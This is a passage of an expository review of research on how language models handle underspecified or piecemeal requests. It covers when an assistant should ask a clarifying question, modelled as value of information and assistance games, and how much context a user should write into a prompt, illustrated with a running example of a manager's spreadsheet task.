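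Some human matchers in the basket task asked GPT-5.2 questions at first but gave up, apparently because the answers didn't help. In ordinary use, too, people do most of the checking. Shaikh and colleagues (2025) found in logs of conversations with AI systems that the models started grounding, for instance by asking what the user meant, far less often than people did. Zeng and colleagues report that conversations in which grounding failed early tended to go badly later. This is what one would expect if rated answers discourage questions, though logs can't establish the cause.

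### One fact at a time

People often start with a rough request and add details as they think of them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* tests how this affects a model's work. The researchers took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems, and split each into pieces. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

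In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. When the problem is split across several messages, the first contains the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for his snowball fight. Later messages give the rate of 20 an hour, then the target of 60, and finally the melting. A model that answers as soon as it can will divide 60 by 20 and get three hours. But eight snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. To reach the correct answer, the model has to drop its earlier one, which is now part of the text it is reading.

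Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower when the information came in pieces over several messages than when it came all at once. Missing information can't explain the drop, because models kept 95% of their original performance when they received the same pieces as a list in a single message. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to cause the problem.

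The models had lost some ability, but they had mostly become less consistent. The researchers ran each conversation ten times. Scores in the best runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between these and the worst runs (the 10th percentile) more than doubled, to about 50 points. The researchers attribute this to the models filling in missing details with assumptions, proposing full solutions too early, and then relying on those solutions. The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. Their replies were about a third longer, which gave them more room for assumptions.

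Repeating the facts only partly helped. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it received all the information in a single message and 59.1% when the information came in pieces. When the user ended the piecemeal conversation by restating everything in one message, the score was 76.6%. The earlier messages contained no additional requirements, so something in the earlier exchange was still lowering the model's score.

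The simulated user never objected to a wrong assumption, as a real user might by saying "No, I haven't told you about the melting yet." The models also didn't know that more details were coming. But the simulation made the task easier in other ways, since it ended as soon as a model gave a correct answer and always supplied every fact in the end.

Liu and colleagues reply that the loss comes from a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret their messages, and that more capable models alone won't remove it. GPT-5.2 averaged about 91% on four tasks with complete instructions and 48.5% when the information came in pieces. Adding a mediator, a second model that rewrote the conversation as one complete request for GPT-5.2, raised the score to 72.6%. The same method raised the score of DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning from 60.8% to 81.9%. An ordinary memory system, which stores facts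 from the conversation and retrieves them, raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%.

Liu and colleagues' results support the idea of a misreading, but their theory doesn't fit this experiment well. In their theory, users omit information, so the model can't recover the intention and substitutes that of an average user. By the last message, though, the user has supplied everything, and the mediator works from the same text. One of the mediator's rules, which another model wrote from a handful of past failures, is to collect the user's facts and ignore the AI's replies. That rule separates what the user said from what the model had assumed, which would help with any user, including an average one. Liu and colleagues also report a constant loss of about 60% across models, but in the original results the models kept roughly 60% of their performance.

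Training can remove much of the loss. When Chen, Wu and Leskovec trained five small models to wait for the details before answering, the models recovered at least 75% of what they had lost on arithmetic problems. So the original models could already solve these problems, but lost marks because they tended to answer too soon.

More recent models still lose performance when information comes in pieces. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reports a similar test of five models. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and the older GPT-4o lost 19.3. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete instructions but did not have the smallest loss, so a model's score on complete instructions was a poor guide to how well it would handle instructions given gradually.

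Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' own earlier replies hurt their performance. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model answer the final message again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points, but the effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tasks where the model had to call software functions. They fell by 13.3 points on programming tasks, perhaps because the deleted replies contained useful drafts. Among conversations with a simple right or wrong outcome, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

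Some of these answers would have changed anyway, since a model can answer differently each time it runs. To account for this, the researchers reran 40 conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B, both with and without its earlier replies. Removing those replies raised scores by about 36 points more than a plain rerun did. The researchers had picked conversations that had gone badly, so the average benefit would be smaller, but the comparison shows that a model's earlier guesses can mislead it later.

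### Do models have any common ground with their users?

Some researchers think models lack common ground altogether. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that people can converse because their pictures of the physical, social and mental world overlap, and that language models have "no stable representation" of such an overlap. He proposes that engineers build one explicitly with conventional software. His main reason is that nobody can construct a manageable theory of a network with billions of connections, so its behavior in untested cases can't be guaranteed. That is a reason not to rely on a model's common ground where safety depends on it. It doesn't show that the common ground is missing, because without such a theory nobody can determine what a network fails to represent either.

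Experiments show that models infer much of what speakers leave unsaid. GPT-5.1 filled Pia's gaps correctly 98% of the time, which it could do only by assuming roughly what a human listener would. But a correct guess isn't enough for common ground in Clark's sense. The partners also need a shared basis, such as an earlier exchange, that each can count on the other to use.

Poelitz and colleagues designed their benchmark to test this. A helper sees a pattern of four tiles and has to get a worker to rebuild it from a set of 24 similar tiles. The same four tiles reappear in new arrangements over four puzzles, so partners who remember what they agreed on should get faster and make fewer mistakes. Forty people each played with GPT-4.1, half of them as the helper. In half of the games, the helper could also see the worker's board.

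Pairs solved more puzzles when the helper could see the board, as human pairs do, but they didn't become more accurate from one puzzle to the next in either condition. In earlier studies, human pairs talked more to compensate when the helper couldn't see the board. The pairs in this study didn't talk more in that condition, and they asked for clarification and corrected each other less than the pairs with a shared view.

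The conversations suggest why. In one game where GPT-4.1 was the helper and couldn't see the board, the person placed a tile and asked, "is that right?" The model replied that it couldn't see their progress and went on to the next tile instead of asking them to describe what they had done. In another game, a person told the model to rotate a striped tile 90 degrees. When the tile came up again in the next puzzle, the model placed it the old way and the person had to repeat the correction.

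People adapted to GPT-4.1 more than it adapted to them. The model referred to tiles by the code numbers in its software, such as "ID 18", and some participants adopted these numbers as a shared convention, even though they then had to remember them or ask the model for a list. The model also kept using its own long descriptions, which its partners hardly ever used.

Poelitz and colleagues limit their findings to GPT-4.1, which dates from 2025, and a newer model may well keep track of the striped tile. The same distinction applies to the manager, though. She can reasonably expect a capable model to have learned already that companies don't usually give customers' phone numbers to outsiders. If she corrects its reading of "clean up" this month, she has less reason to expect it to apply the correction next month, even if her message is still in the text it receives.

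## When a system should ask, and what

A system that may not remember a manager's correction from last month could still produce the right spreadsheet if it asked which task she meant. But if it asked about every gap in every request, she would spend more time answering than it saved her. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) traces a common way of handling this trade-off to Paek and Horvitz, who proposed in 2000 that a system keep a probability for each possible intention, then ask or act, whichever has the higher expected value.

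### What a question is worth

Suppose a right result is worth 10 points to the manager and a wrong one nothing. Having to answer a question that settles which task she wants subtracts 1 point. If the only information available is that 60% of managers who write this request want A, doing A straight away is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6 points on average. Asking first is worth 10 − 1, or 9 points, so the system should ask.

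Now suppose the system has seen her calendar and is 95% sure of A. Acting is worth 9.5 points and asking is still worth 9, so the question would waste her time. But if a wrong result would also do 20 points of harm, perhaps by overwriting the only copy of the file, acting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20, or 8.5 points, and the system should ask even though it is 95% sure.

| Chance that the best guess is right | Extra loss from a wrong result | Value of acting | Value of asking |
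|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| 95% | 0 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 95% | 20 | 8.5 | 9 |

In general, if a right result is worth R, a wrong one loses L, a question costs c and the best guess is right with probability p, the system should ask when

(1 − p) × (R + L) > c

The left side is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the difference in value between a right result and a wrong one. In the manager's case, if a wrong result is merely useless, the system should ask whenever it is less than 90% sure. The threshold rises to about 97% if a wrong result also loses 20 points.

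Many questions settle only part of the matter. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a version of the rule that covers them. Let b(θ) be the probability that the user has intention θ, and U(θ, a) the value of action a to a user with that intention. The best the system can do without asking is

V(b) = max Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a)

where the sum runs over intentions and the maximum over actions. If the system asks question q, it may hear any of several answers y, and each would change its probabilities from b to b_y. The *value of information* of the question is the expected improvement:

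VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q) × V(b_y) − V(b)

The system asks the question whose expected benefit most exceeds the burden of asking it, then repeats the calculation with the answer. It acts when no question's expected benefit outweighs that burden.

A simpler rule, such as asking whenever confidence falls below a fixed level of 80%, ignores what is at stake. In one test by Dong and colleagues, a correct guess at an animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. Suppose a system is 90% sure in both cases, and asking a question that would settle the matter deducts 0.2 points. Before that deduction, the question would gain 0.1 points on average for the animal and 1 point for the diagnosis, so the system should ask only about the diagnosis. Across four kinds of task, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rule of asking only when the expected gain exceeds the deduction matched or beat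 the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

The rule needs accurate probabilities, which the model supplies itself in this method. If the model assigns A a probability of 95% when the true figure is 60%, it will calculate that acting is worth 9.5 points, skip the question, and earn 6 on average. Somebody also has to decide how many points to deduct for asking. One point may be about right while the manager is at her desk, but far too low if the system has to wait until she gets off a plane.

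### Choosing between questions

Suppose the system asks, "Is this only about formatting?" Of a hundred managers, 60 say yes, and the system does A, which is right for all of them. For the 40 who say no, the system does B, which is right for the 20 who want duplicates removed. The question raises the success rate from 60% to 80%. After subtracting the penalty for asking, this question is worth 7 points, compared with 6 for acting at once and 9 for a question that reveals exactly what each manager wants.

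If the manager answers "no", a second question, about duplicates, is worth asking. If the answer is "no" again, so is a third, about lapsed customers. The sequence takes 1.6 questions on average, so it is worth 8.4 points. A single message listing all four tasks is worth 9 if it burdens the manager no more than a yes-or-no question, but only 8 if reading the list doubles the burden.

A more informative question isn't always more useful. "Do you want duplicates removed?" also raises the success rate to 80%, because the system does B for the 20 managers who say yes and A for the rest. The answer gives only 0.72 bits of information, compared with 0.97 for the question about formatting, but if the system can ask only once, the two questions are equally useful.

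An answer can be informative without helping a system decide what to do. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers would tell the agent something about them but couldn't affect the choice, whereas asking when they need to arrive may settle it. Some methods nevertheless score questions by information alone. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), for example, rewards a question for moving the model's probabilities towards the user's true goal.

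Covering the alternatives can also be better than asking, as with the two copies of the spreadsheet. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains a model to ask which year someone means when a company's table lists an operating loss carryforward for both 2018 and 2019, but a reply giving both figures would take only a moment to read.

### Assistance games

So far, the manager has only supplied answers. She also chooses what to write and do in the first place, and may choose with the system in mind. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game, now usually called an *assistance game*. A human and a robot act in the same world, and both receive the human's reward, which depends on a quantity θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a prior over θ and treats what the human does as evidence about it. Sharing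 the reward gives the human a reason to teach the robot about θ and the robot a reason to learn.

An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's goal by watching them and assuming they are doing the task as well as they can. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that watching someone work efficiently is often a poor way to learn. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would show it where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Neither happens if the robot silently watches an expert.

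In one example, the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.51, so the human barely prefers paperclips, and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

If the human ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot infers only that θ is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each item, hers are worth 1, which is 0.02 less, but the robot can tell that she has little preference between them and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as if alone is not, in general, the human's best strategy. Similarly, the manager spends ten seconds typing "the auditors are getting a copy" to give the system context.

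They also prove that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to solving a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. In a POMDP, an agent acts step by step in a situation that changes in response, but it can observe only part of that situation. The agent keeps probabilities for the hidden part, which in an assistance game is θ, and updates them as it goes.

The best pair of strategies assumes that the human and the robot have coordinated perfectly in advance and share the same prior. A manager and a system she started using last week meet neither condition. The strategies are also hard to compute, and most early experiments had about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extended the method to an environment with roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

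### Acting first and taking corrections

The manager can also correct the system after it acts. Suppose it tidies the formatting in a copy of the file, and she can reply "No, I meant the duplicates," which subtracts 1 point, just as answering a question would. Acting first is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6 points, which is better than asking because she has to reply only when the guess is wrong.

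This advantage disappears if a correction subtracts more than 2.5 points, for instance because she has to read the whole sheet to see what the system did. It also disappears if she often misses mistakes. If she accepted 39% of wrong results, as people who had answered no questions did in the smart-lock experiment, acting first would be worth only 8.2 points. And she can't correct an e-mail that has already gone out. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the related point that handing a decision to someone else helps most before an agent commits itself and may help less as the side effects of its actions build up.

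Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a system that treats a conversation as an assistance game in which requests, questions, answers and corrections are all moves. A language model lists several things the user might intend and scores how well each fits the conversation. For each possible question, the system simulates the user's answer and estimates how good its next action would be. It does the same for acting now and hearing a correction, then picks the best option after allowing for the burden of each.

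On a set of ambiguous factual questions where the user could correct the answers, this was the only method tested that reduced the total number of clarifying questions and corrections. In a simulated kitchen, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56 to 59% of those preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. When it had examples of other users' preferences to learn from, it did about 6 percentage points better than a system that always asked. Without those examples, it matched that system with far fewer questions. All the users in both tests were simulated.

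When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let ordinary models decide whether to ask questions, the models generally asked fewer as their reasoning effort increased. The extra reasoning seems to have gone into composing an answer rather than checking whether the model had enough information to give one.

### Finding one task among fifteen

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models find out what a user wants, separately from how well they carry it out. Ambig-SWE, an earlier benchmark, gives coding agents incomplete instructions and measures whether they complete the task. Dai and colleagues point out that such tests make it hard to tell whether a model misread the task or executed it badly. Their own test ends when the model says it is ready to start.

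The hidden state in this POMDP is the user's task and how much of it the user has revealed. The tested model sees only the conversation. A second model plays the user, opening with a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy" when the task is to buy a particular toy excavator, and becoming more specific as the conversation goes on. After each turn, the tested model ranks 15 candidate tasks in a separate thread, only one of which is correct. For shopping, the other 14 are products from the same Amazon search. For office work and programming, a language model wrote them by changing details of the real task.

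A random guess would be right 6.7% of the time. When the 14 models committed to a task, they ranked the right one first in an average of 22% of shopping conversations, 28% of office ones and 32% of programming ones. The best model in each category reached 54%, 40% and 61%.

All 14 models did well on shopping tasks with full details, scoring between 81 and 88%. That score gives partial credit for ranking suitable products near the top, so it isn't directly comparable to the 22%. Although the models were almost equally good at this task, they differed nearly threefold in how high they ranked the right product after a conversation. Their abilities varied more on office work and programming, where ability accounted for 43% and 50% of the variation in these rankings. More capable models tend to be better at finding the task, but much of the difference comes from something else.

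One such difference is how many turns a model takes before committing. GPT-5.4 committed after one or two turns on average in all three categories, the Gemini and Claude models after four to six, and Qwen3.5-9B after six to nine. Waiting longer didn't ensure accuracy, since Qwen3.5-9B was right on only 16% of the shopping tasks. The timing can also vary for the same model. In a later test with real shoppers who already had a product in mind, GPT-5.4 took 12 turns on average.

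To compare the models with people, Dai and colleagues had 50 participants take the assistant's role, each for one of five products. Participants could exchange up to 15 turns with the simulated user before ranking the candidates. They ranked the right product first 48% of the time. On the same products, the median model did so about 25% of the time and the best model 37%. The 48% isn't comparable with the earlier 22 to 32%, because these conversations opened with more concrete requests.

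People's advantage came from what they asked. When the models guessed from the people's conversations, the models' median score rose to 49.5%, and eight models beat the people's own guesses. People's lead varied by product. They did far better on an antacid and a pair of wellington boots, but most models did better on dog treats. People scored below every model on another measure in the study, which rewards ranking the right product highly and subtracts a little for each turn. They ranked the right product first more often, but when they missed it, they tended to rank it lower than the models did.

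Dai and colleagues ran every model with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and none of the 14 is among today's leading models, so current systems may do better. More reasoning alone might not help, given what Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found. The scores also depend on how the simulated user behaves, and they rose when the researchers stopped it from revealing its intention gradually. Real users produced similar results in a separate check, but they brought products they had already purchased, so it doesn't cover the vaguest requests.

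The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B to do better at shopping. Training on examples raised its success rate from 15% to 20%, and rewarding it for ranking the right product highly in few turns raised it to 24%. The second method also reduced the share of conversations in which the model was both confident and wrong, from 53% before training to 19% afterwards. A system that decides by value of information needs this ability to recognise its own uncertainty. On the five products from the human study, however, the trained model was right 27.5% of the time, about the same as the untrained one.

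### Training models to ask better questions

Deciding whether to ask and deciding what to ask are different skills, and *Clarify or Answer* (Cao, Wen and Wang, 2026) trains a separate model for each. In one example, the system is asked whether a photograph was taken in the first or second half of the year. It can judge the season from the picture, but needs to know the country to work out the month. Asking one question improved accuracy substantially. Further questions added little, which is unsurprising on the main dataset because it includes only cases with exactly one missing fact.

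Training a model to choose questions requires some measure of what each question achieved. To get one, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. A simulated user knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant then wrote a description for an image generator, and its reward was the share of removed details it had recovered.

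When allowed one question per hidden detail, the untrained model recovered 28% of the details and the trained model recovered 78%. When neither could ask questions, they recovered 15% and 14%, so the training had improved the model's questions and not its guesses. The trained model was less good at judging when to stop asking. When it could choose how many questions to ask, it asked fewer than one per detail and recovered fewer details.

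Pranav M R and colleagues then tested it with 76 people, who each tried to reproduce six photographs by writing a prompt and answering questions for as long as they liked. With the trained assistant, they answered 2.8 questions per picture, compared with 4.9 for the untrained one. They also finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, and their images matched the photographs better. But each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17 words longer, so participants read and wrote more in total even though they replied less often. Counting questions alone would therefore exaggerate how much effort they saved. Participants could also look at the photograph throughout, which makes answering easier than it is for users who haven't yet worked out what they want.

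A conversation that goes well after a question might have gone just as well without it. Huang and colleagues therefore measure a question's value during training by running the same conversation twice from the same point, once with the question and once with the agent carrying on as it otherwise would have, and comparing the results. The value depends on the agent as well as the user, since an answer doesn't help an agent that ignores it. It can also change as the agent learns, so the method keeps measuring it. When the researchers stopped updating the values early, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

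With a small model, Qwen3-4B, the method had the highest average score in all ten test settings. On travel planning it scored 64%, compared with 50% for the next best method, but some of its other leads were smaller than the variation between runs. Huang and colleagues also tried using information gain instead of measured value to decide which questions to explore during training. Compared with no guidance, this raised scores in four of six settings but lowered them on airline and telecom tasks, perhaps because informative questions used up turns the agent needed for the work. These tests also used simulated users.

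### Questions that users cannot answer

A system can ask the right question and still learn nothing if the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this with software bug reports in *Asking What Matters*. People who report a bug can usually give their Python version or paste in an error message, but they are unlikely to know the order in which the program's internal components run, even if that would help the agent most.

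Removing information from real bug reports cut a coding agent's success rate from 44% to 24%. Missing error messages were most strongly associated with failure, although the ranking of the different kinds of information was uncertain. The researchers then trained a small model to ask questions before the agent started work. They rewarded it for asking about information missing from the report, avoiding stock questions, asking what the user could answer, and focusing on the information that mattered most. A simulated user answered from the full report, and a question counted as answerable if the full report contained information that the shortened one lacked.

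| What the agent had to work from | Bugs fixed | Questions per report | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete report only | 22.4% | – | – |
| Answers to GPT-5 nano's questions | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| Answers to GPT-5's questions | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| Answers to the trained model's questions | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| The same, trained without the reward for answerable questions | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
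| Full report | 41.6% | – | – |

The trained model fixed about as many bugs as GPT-5, with a difference of three across 250 reports, and asked 41% fewer questions. Only about a third of either model's questions were answerable. A real user might know things that aren't in the report, or might have forgotten some of what it contains.

Asking more questions didn't reliably help. Success levelled off as the number of questions grew, while the share that users could answer fell. A system probably asks its best questions first, so later ones recover less information. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's context with useless text. They cite a drop in success to 24.4% when the model was trained without the reward for answerable questions. But the share of answerable questions hardly changed, and GPT-5 nano did better with the same share,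 so the model trained without that reward may have asked worse questions in some other way.

Sometimes the best choice is to ask nothing. For one bug report, GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer, and GPT-5 nano asked only for information the report already contained. The trained model asked no questions.

Questions can also do harm that the manager doesn't notice. People in the smart-lock experiment checked results less after answering questions, so a system that asks and then gets the task wrong may do more damage than expected from the simple calculation.

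### Goals that seem too obvious to mention

A system can also avoid some questions by working out which unstated wishes it can satisfy without asking. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, imagine a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. She expects to cross the river and walk through the city centre, which she wants to see. She doesn't mention this because she thinks every route goes that way. The agent knows about the metro, which she has never heard of, and sends her that way, so she misses the city centre.

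Tulli and colleagues call a place that every route must pass through a *bottleneck*. Their method lists the bottlenecks in each picture of the city the tourist might have, since these are the places she might want to visit without mentioning them. It then works out which of them a single route can include. If one route covers them all, the agent can take it without asking. Otherwise, it first asks about the places it can't reach at all, because it can't guarantee a satisfactory route until she says whether these matter.

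A system could treat the spreadsheet the same way. It needs to ask whether the manager will want the lapsed customers later only if it can't keep the original file, for example because company rules require deleting it.

In the largest simulated maze, this method needed 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 for asking about every bottleneck. It saved no questions in a four-room environment of the same size, which had few bottlenecks. In a study of 54 people, 68.5% preferred a robot that asked one well-chosen question to one that asked about everything, which meant 22 questions for a city tour or 5 for fetching coffee. The preference was statistically clear for the tour but not for the coffee.

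The method assumes that users always answer correctly, but only 68% of the participants' answers matched what the robot needed to know to do the task as well as possible. On a question about loading coffee beans, nearly everyone chose the wrong answer. If the manager were right only 68% of the time about which task she wanted, and the system acted on her answer, asking would be worth 5.8 points, slightly less than doing A without asking.

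## What to tell the system, and how much

A manager can avoid some of these questions by putting more into the request. *AI Assisted Work*, an essay for managers, proposes that a prompt is sufficient when an agent can finish the work "without arbitrary choice". According to the essay, managers treat language models like good employees, who find out a lot of background on their own. Managers have stopped noticing this, so they don't think to give the background to a model that has little besides the prompt to go on.

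In the essay's main example, an executive asks a model to read the last five quarterly earnings reports and write a memo suggesting a strategy that fixes any shortfalls in the current approach. The reports probably don't state how much risk the company is willing to take, and without that the model can't tell a shortfall from a risk the company has accepted. The memo will cite the right numbers and look thorough even if the model confuses the two. In the better version, the executive adds that any sign of a future liquidity crunch is unacceptable, and that the company can draw on its credit lines as long as recurring revenue stays above a certain level. The model couldn't have got this from general knowledge, because it depends on how this executive responds to risk.

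By the same test, neither "Make no mistakes!" nor telling the model that it is an expert engineer adds anything to a prompt. "Design an appealing dashboard" fails because only the person asking knows what appeals to them. To check a prompt, the essay recommends a version of the dark-room test in which the person is a stranger who is an expert in the subject and has only the prompt and the available information.

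The essay then gives readers an exercise in which "Build a login screen using the brand kit I provided earlier" is insufficient, but becomes sufficient if the user asks for a visual design matching the most popular app on the App Store. The essay doesn't explain why. Presumably, a stranger can look up the most popular app but not the user's taste.

Even the second prompt leaves the stranger some choices, since the popular app's colours may clash with the brand kit. A more serious weakness of the example is that a prompt can remove a choice without getting the user what they want. A user who asked for the colours of the Norwegian flag would settle the palette completely but might hate the result.

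### Choices the user cares about

Almost every prompt would fail the essay's test if it were taken literally. Anyone who edits a spreadsheet has to choose column widths, a file name and dozens of other details. Thirty independent choices with two options each allow more than a billion results. If the manager cares about only three of those choices, more than a hundred million of the results would suit her equally well.

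A *sufficient specification* is therefore better defined as a request with enough context that a competent stranger doesn't have to guess about any choice the user cares about. "What is 17 times 23?" meets this definition even though it doesn't specify a font for the answer, because the user presumably doesn't care about the font.

Users care about some choices more than others, and writing takes effort, so the rule for deciding when to ask a question also applies here. A detail is worth writing down when

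(1 − p) × L > w

where p is the probability that the system would get the detail right without it, L is what the user loses if the system gets it wrong, and w is the effort of writing it. Suppose a right result is worth 10 points to the manager, as before, and a sentence takes 0.2 points of effort. If the system has a 10% chance of choosing a date format she dislikes, and this would lose her half a point, the expected loss is 0.05 points and she can leave the format out. If it has a 10% chance of overwriting the only copy of the file, and this would lose her 30 points, the expected loss is 3 points and she should write the sentence.

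The manager has to estimate p herself. Since speakers tend to overestimate how well others understand them, she will probably set it too high and write too little.

### The spreadsheet request, rewritten

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists three things a user has to convey to an agent: what it should achieve, which preferences it should respect, and what it should do differently next time. In the paper's example, an agent fixing a software bug may not take into account that the fix has to work with older versions, may repair the program without updating the tests, or may remove an unrelated feature.

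A written request for a single task can cover the goal and the preferences in more detail. Suppose the manager's visitors on Friday are from an outside agency. She could write:

> An outside agency is coming on Friday to plan a campaign to win back lapsed customers, and they'll take away a copy of the customer spreadsheet. I removed the duplicates last week, so leave any rows that look alike. Please take out names, phone numbers, and e-mail and street addresses, but keep the customer numbers. Work on a copy, save it in the Friday folder and don't send it to anyone. It's ready when an outsider could see what each customer bought and when, but couldn't contact any of them. If you aren't sure about a column, leave it out and tell me.

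| What she adds | Kind of information | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The agency wants to win back lapsed customers | Purpose | C, which would delete the customers the meeting is about |
| Outsiders will take away a copy | Audience | A on its own, which would leave phone numbers in the file |
| She has already removed the duplicates | State of things | B |
| Take out names and contact details, keep customer numbers | Constraints | Versions of D that remove too little or too much |
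| Work on a copy, save it, don't send it | Permitted actions | Overwriting the original, or e-mailing the agency |
| An outsider could see purchases but contact nobody | Test of success | Missing a phone number that someone typed in a notes column |
| Leave out doubtful columns and report them | What to do where the instructions run out | A silent guess about job titles, for instance |

In the earlier example of a thousand managers, an agency was on the guest lists of 90 managers who wanted D, 30 who wanted A, 10 who wanted B and 5 who wanted C. Learning about the agency raises the probability of D from 10% to 67%. Ruling out B and C raises it to 90 out of 120, or 75%. The plain instruction to take out names and contact details removes most of the remaining uncertainty.

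Even with that one useful instruction, the manager has a reason to explain the purpose, because she can't foresee every column. A system given only her list of details to remove might keep the notes column, but one told that the file is going to outsiders has a reason to check it. Explaining the purpose can also reveal a mistake in the instructions. The agency may need postcodes to decide where to advertise, and a system told about the campaign can point this out before it deletes them.

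The new request is about a hundred words long and still doesn't mention formatting. It doesn't need to if the manager doesn't mind whether the columns line up. For a file that only she will see, a one-line request might be enough.

### How much difference added context makes

In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) took 653 questions with pictures from Korean online communities and paired each with a version that stated the missing details, to test the effect on the answers. One person posted a picture and asked whether there were more dragons "besides those 3 baby dragons". The completed version named the game, Genshin Impact, and the character who sets the quest. Another model graded the answers against checklists.

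| Model | Original questions | Completed questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.0% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 21.2% | 43.0% |

Searching the web raised GPT-5's score on the original questions to about 55.6%, still 2 points below its score on the completed questions without a search. A model that doesn't recognise the game has trouble forming a useful search query.

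Choi and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty comes from underspecified questions rather than limits in the models' capabilities. Their method doesn't fully support this. GPT-5.1 wrote the completed versions from the original questions and pictures, using web search to check names, and people then corrected them. A model that could interpret the pictures well enough could therefore have worked out most of the added details itself, and would have gained little from having them written out. This would also explain why the smallest of the three models gained the most. The experiment shows that writing down context can help a model even when it could have worked that context out. The manager's reason for holding a meeting is a different case, because no model could find it in the spreadsheet.

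The gains would probably be smaller for everyday questions, since Choi and colleagues had discarded those that three older models answered well.

Yang and colleagues measured how often three models met a requirement when the prompt stated it and when it didn't. They tested 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate by 22.6 percentage points on average, but in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

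The models did best with requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, where this figure was 70.7%. It was only 22.9% for requirements that apply under certain conditions, such as warning travellers about the weather. So the manager can probably leave out "keep the headings in the first row", but if some customers have asked the company never to share their records, she should say what to do with those records.

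Correct guesses about unstated requirements were also less stable across model updates. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o between May and August 2024, the model became 48% less likely on average to produce text that readers could skim. Across several updates of two model families, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. Someone who sends a request once and checks the result can mostly ignore this. If the manager schedules the same request for every month, she has more reason to include the requirements that the system currently meets without being told.

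### When more context stops helping

Unstated requirements are fragile, but stating them all in one prompt can make models less reliable at meeting each one. Yang and colleagues found that models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, GPT-4o met each of them 85.0% of the time on average, and the smaller Llama-3.3-70B 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, such as making a product description easy to skim while following other rules about its format. Models also did worse on some requirements that had no obvious conflict. GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples, for instance, fell by 81.3%.

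These figures allow a rough estimate of where the benefit runs out. Going from one requirement to 19 lowered GPT-4o's rate for each by about 13.7 points, or 0.76 points per requirement added. Adding the nineteenth therefore takes about 18 × 0.76 = 14 points in total from the other 18. It gains 22.6 points for itself if it is an average requirement, so it is worth including. If the model would have met it 90% of the time anyway, it can gain at most 10 points, and the prompt is better without it. In general, a new requirement helps when

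g > n × d

where g is the gain on that requirement, n is the number already in the prompt and d is the average loss to each of them. This treats all requirements as equally important and assumes a steady decline. A real prompt will fit neither assumption exactly, and an instruction that protects the only copy of a file may be worth more than all the others.

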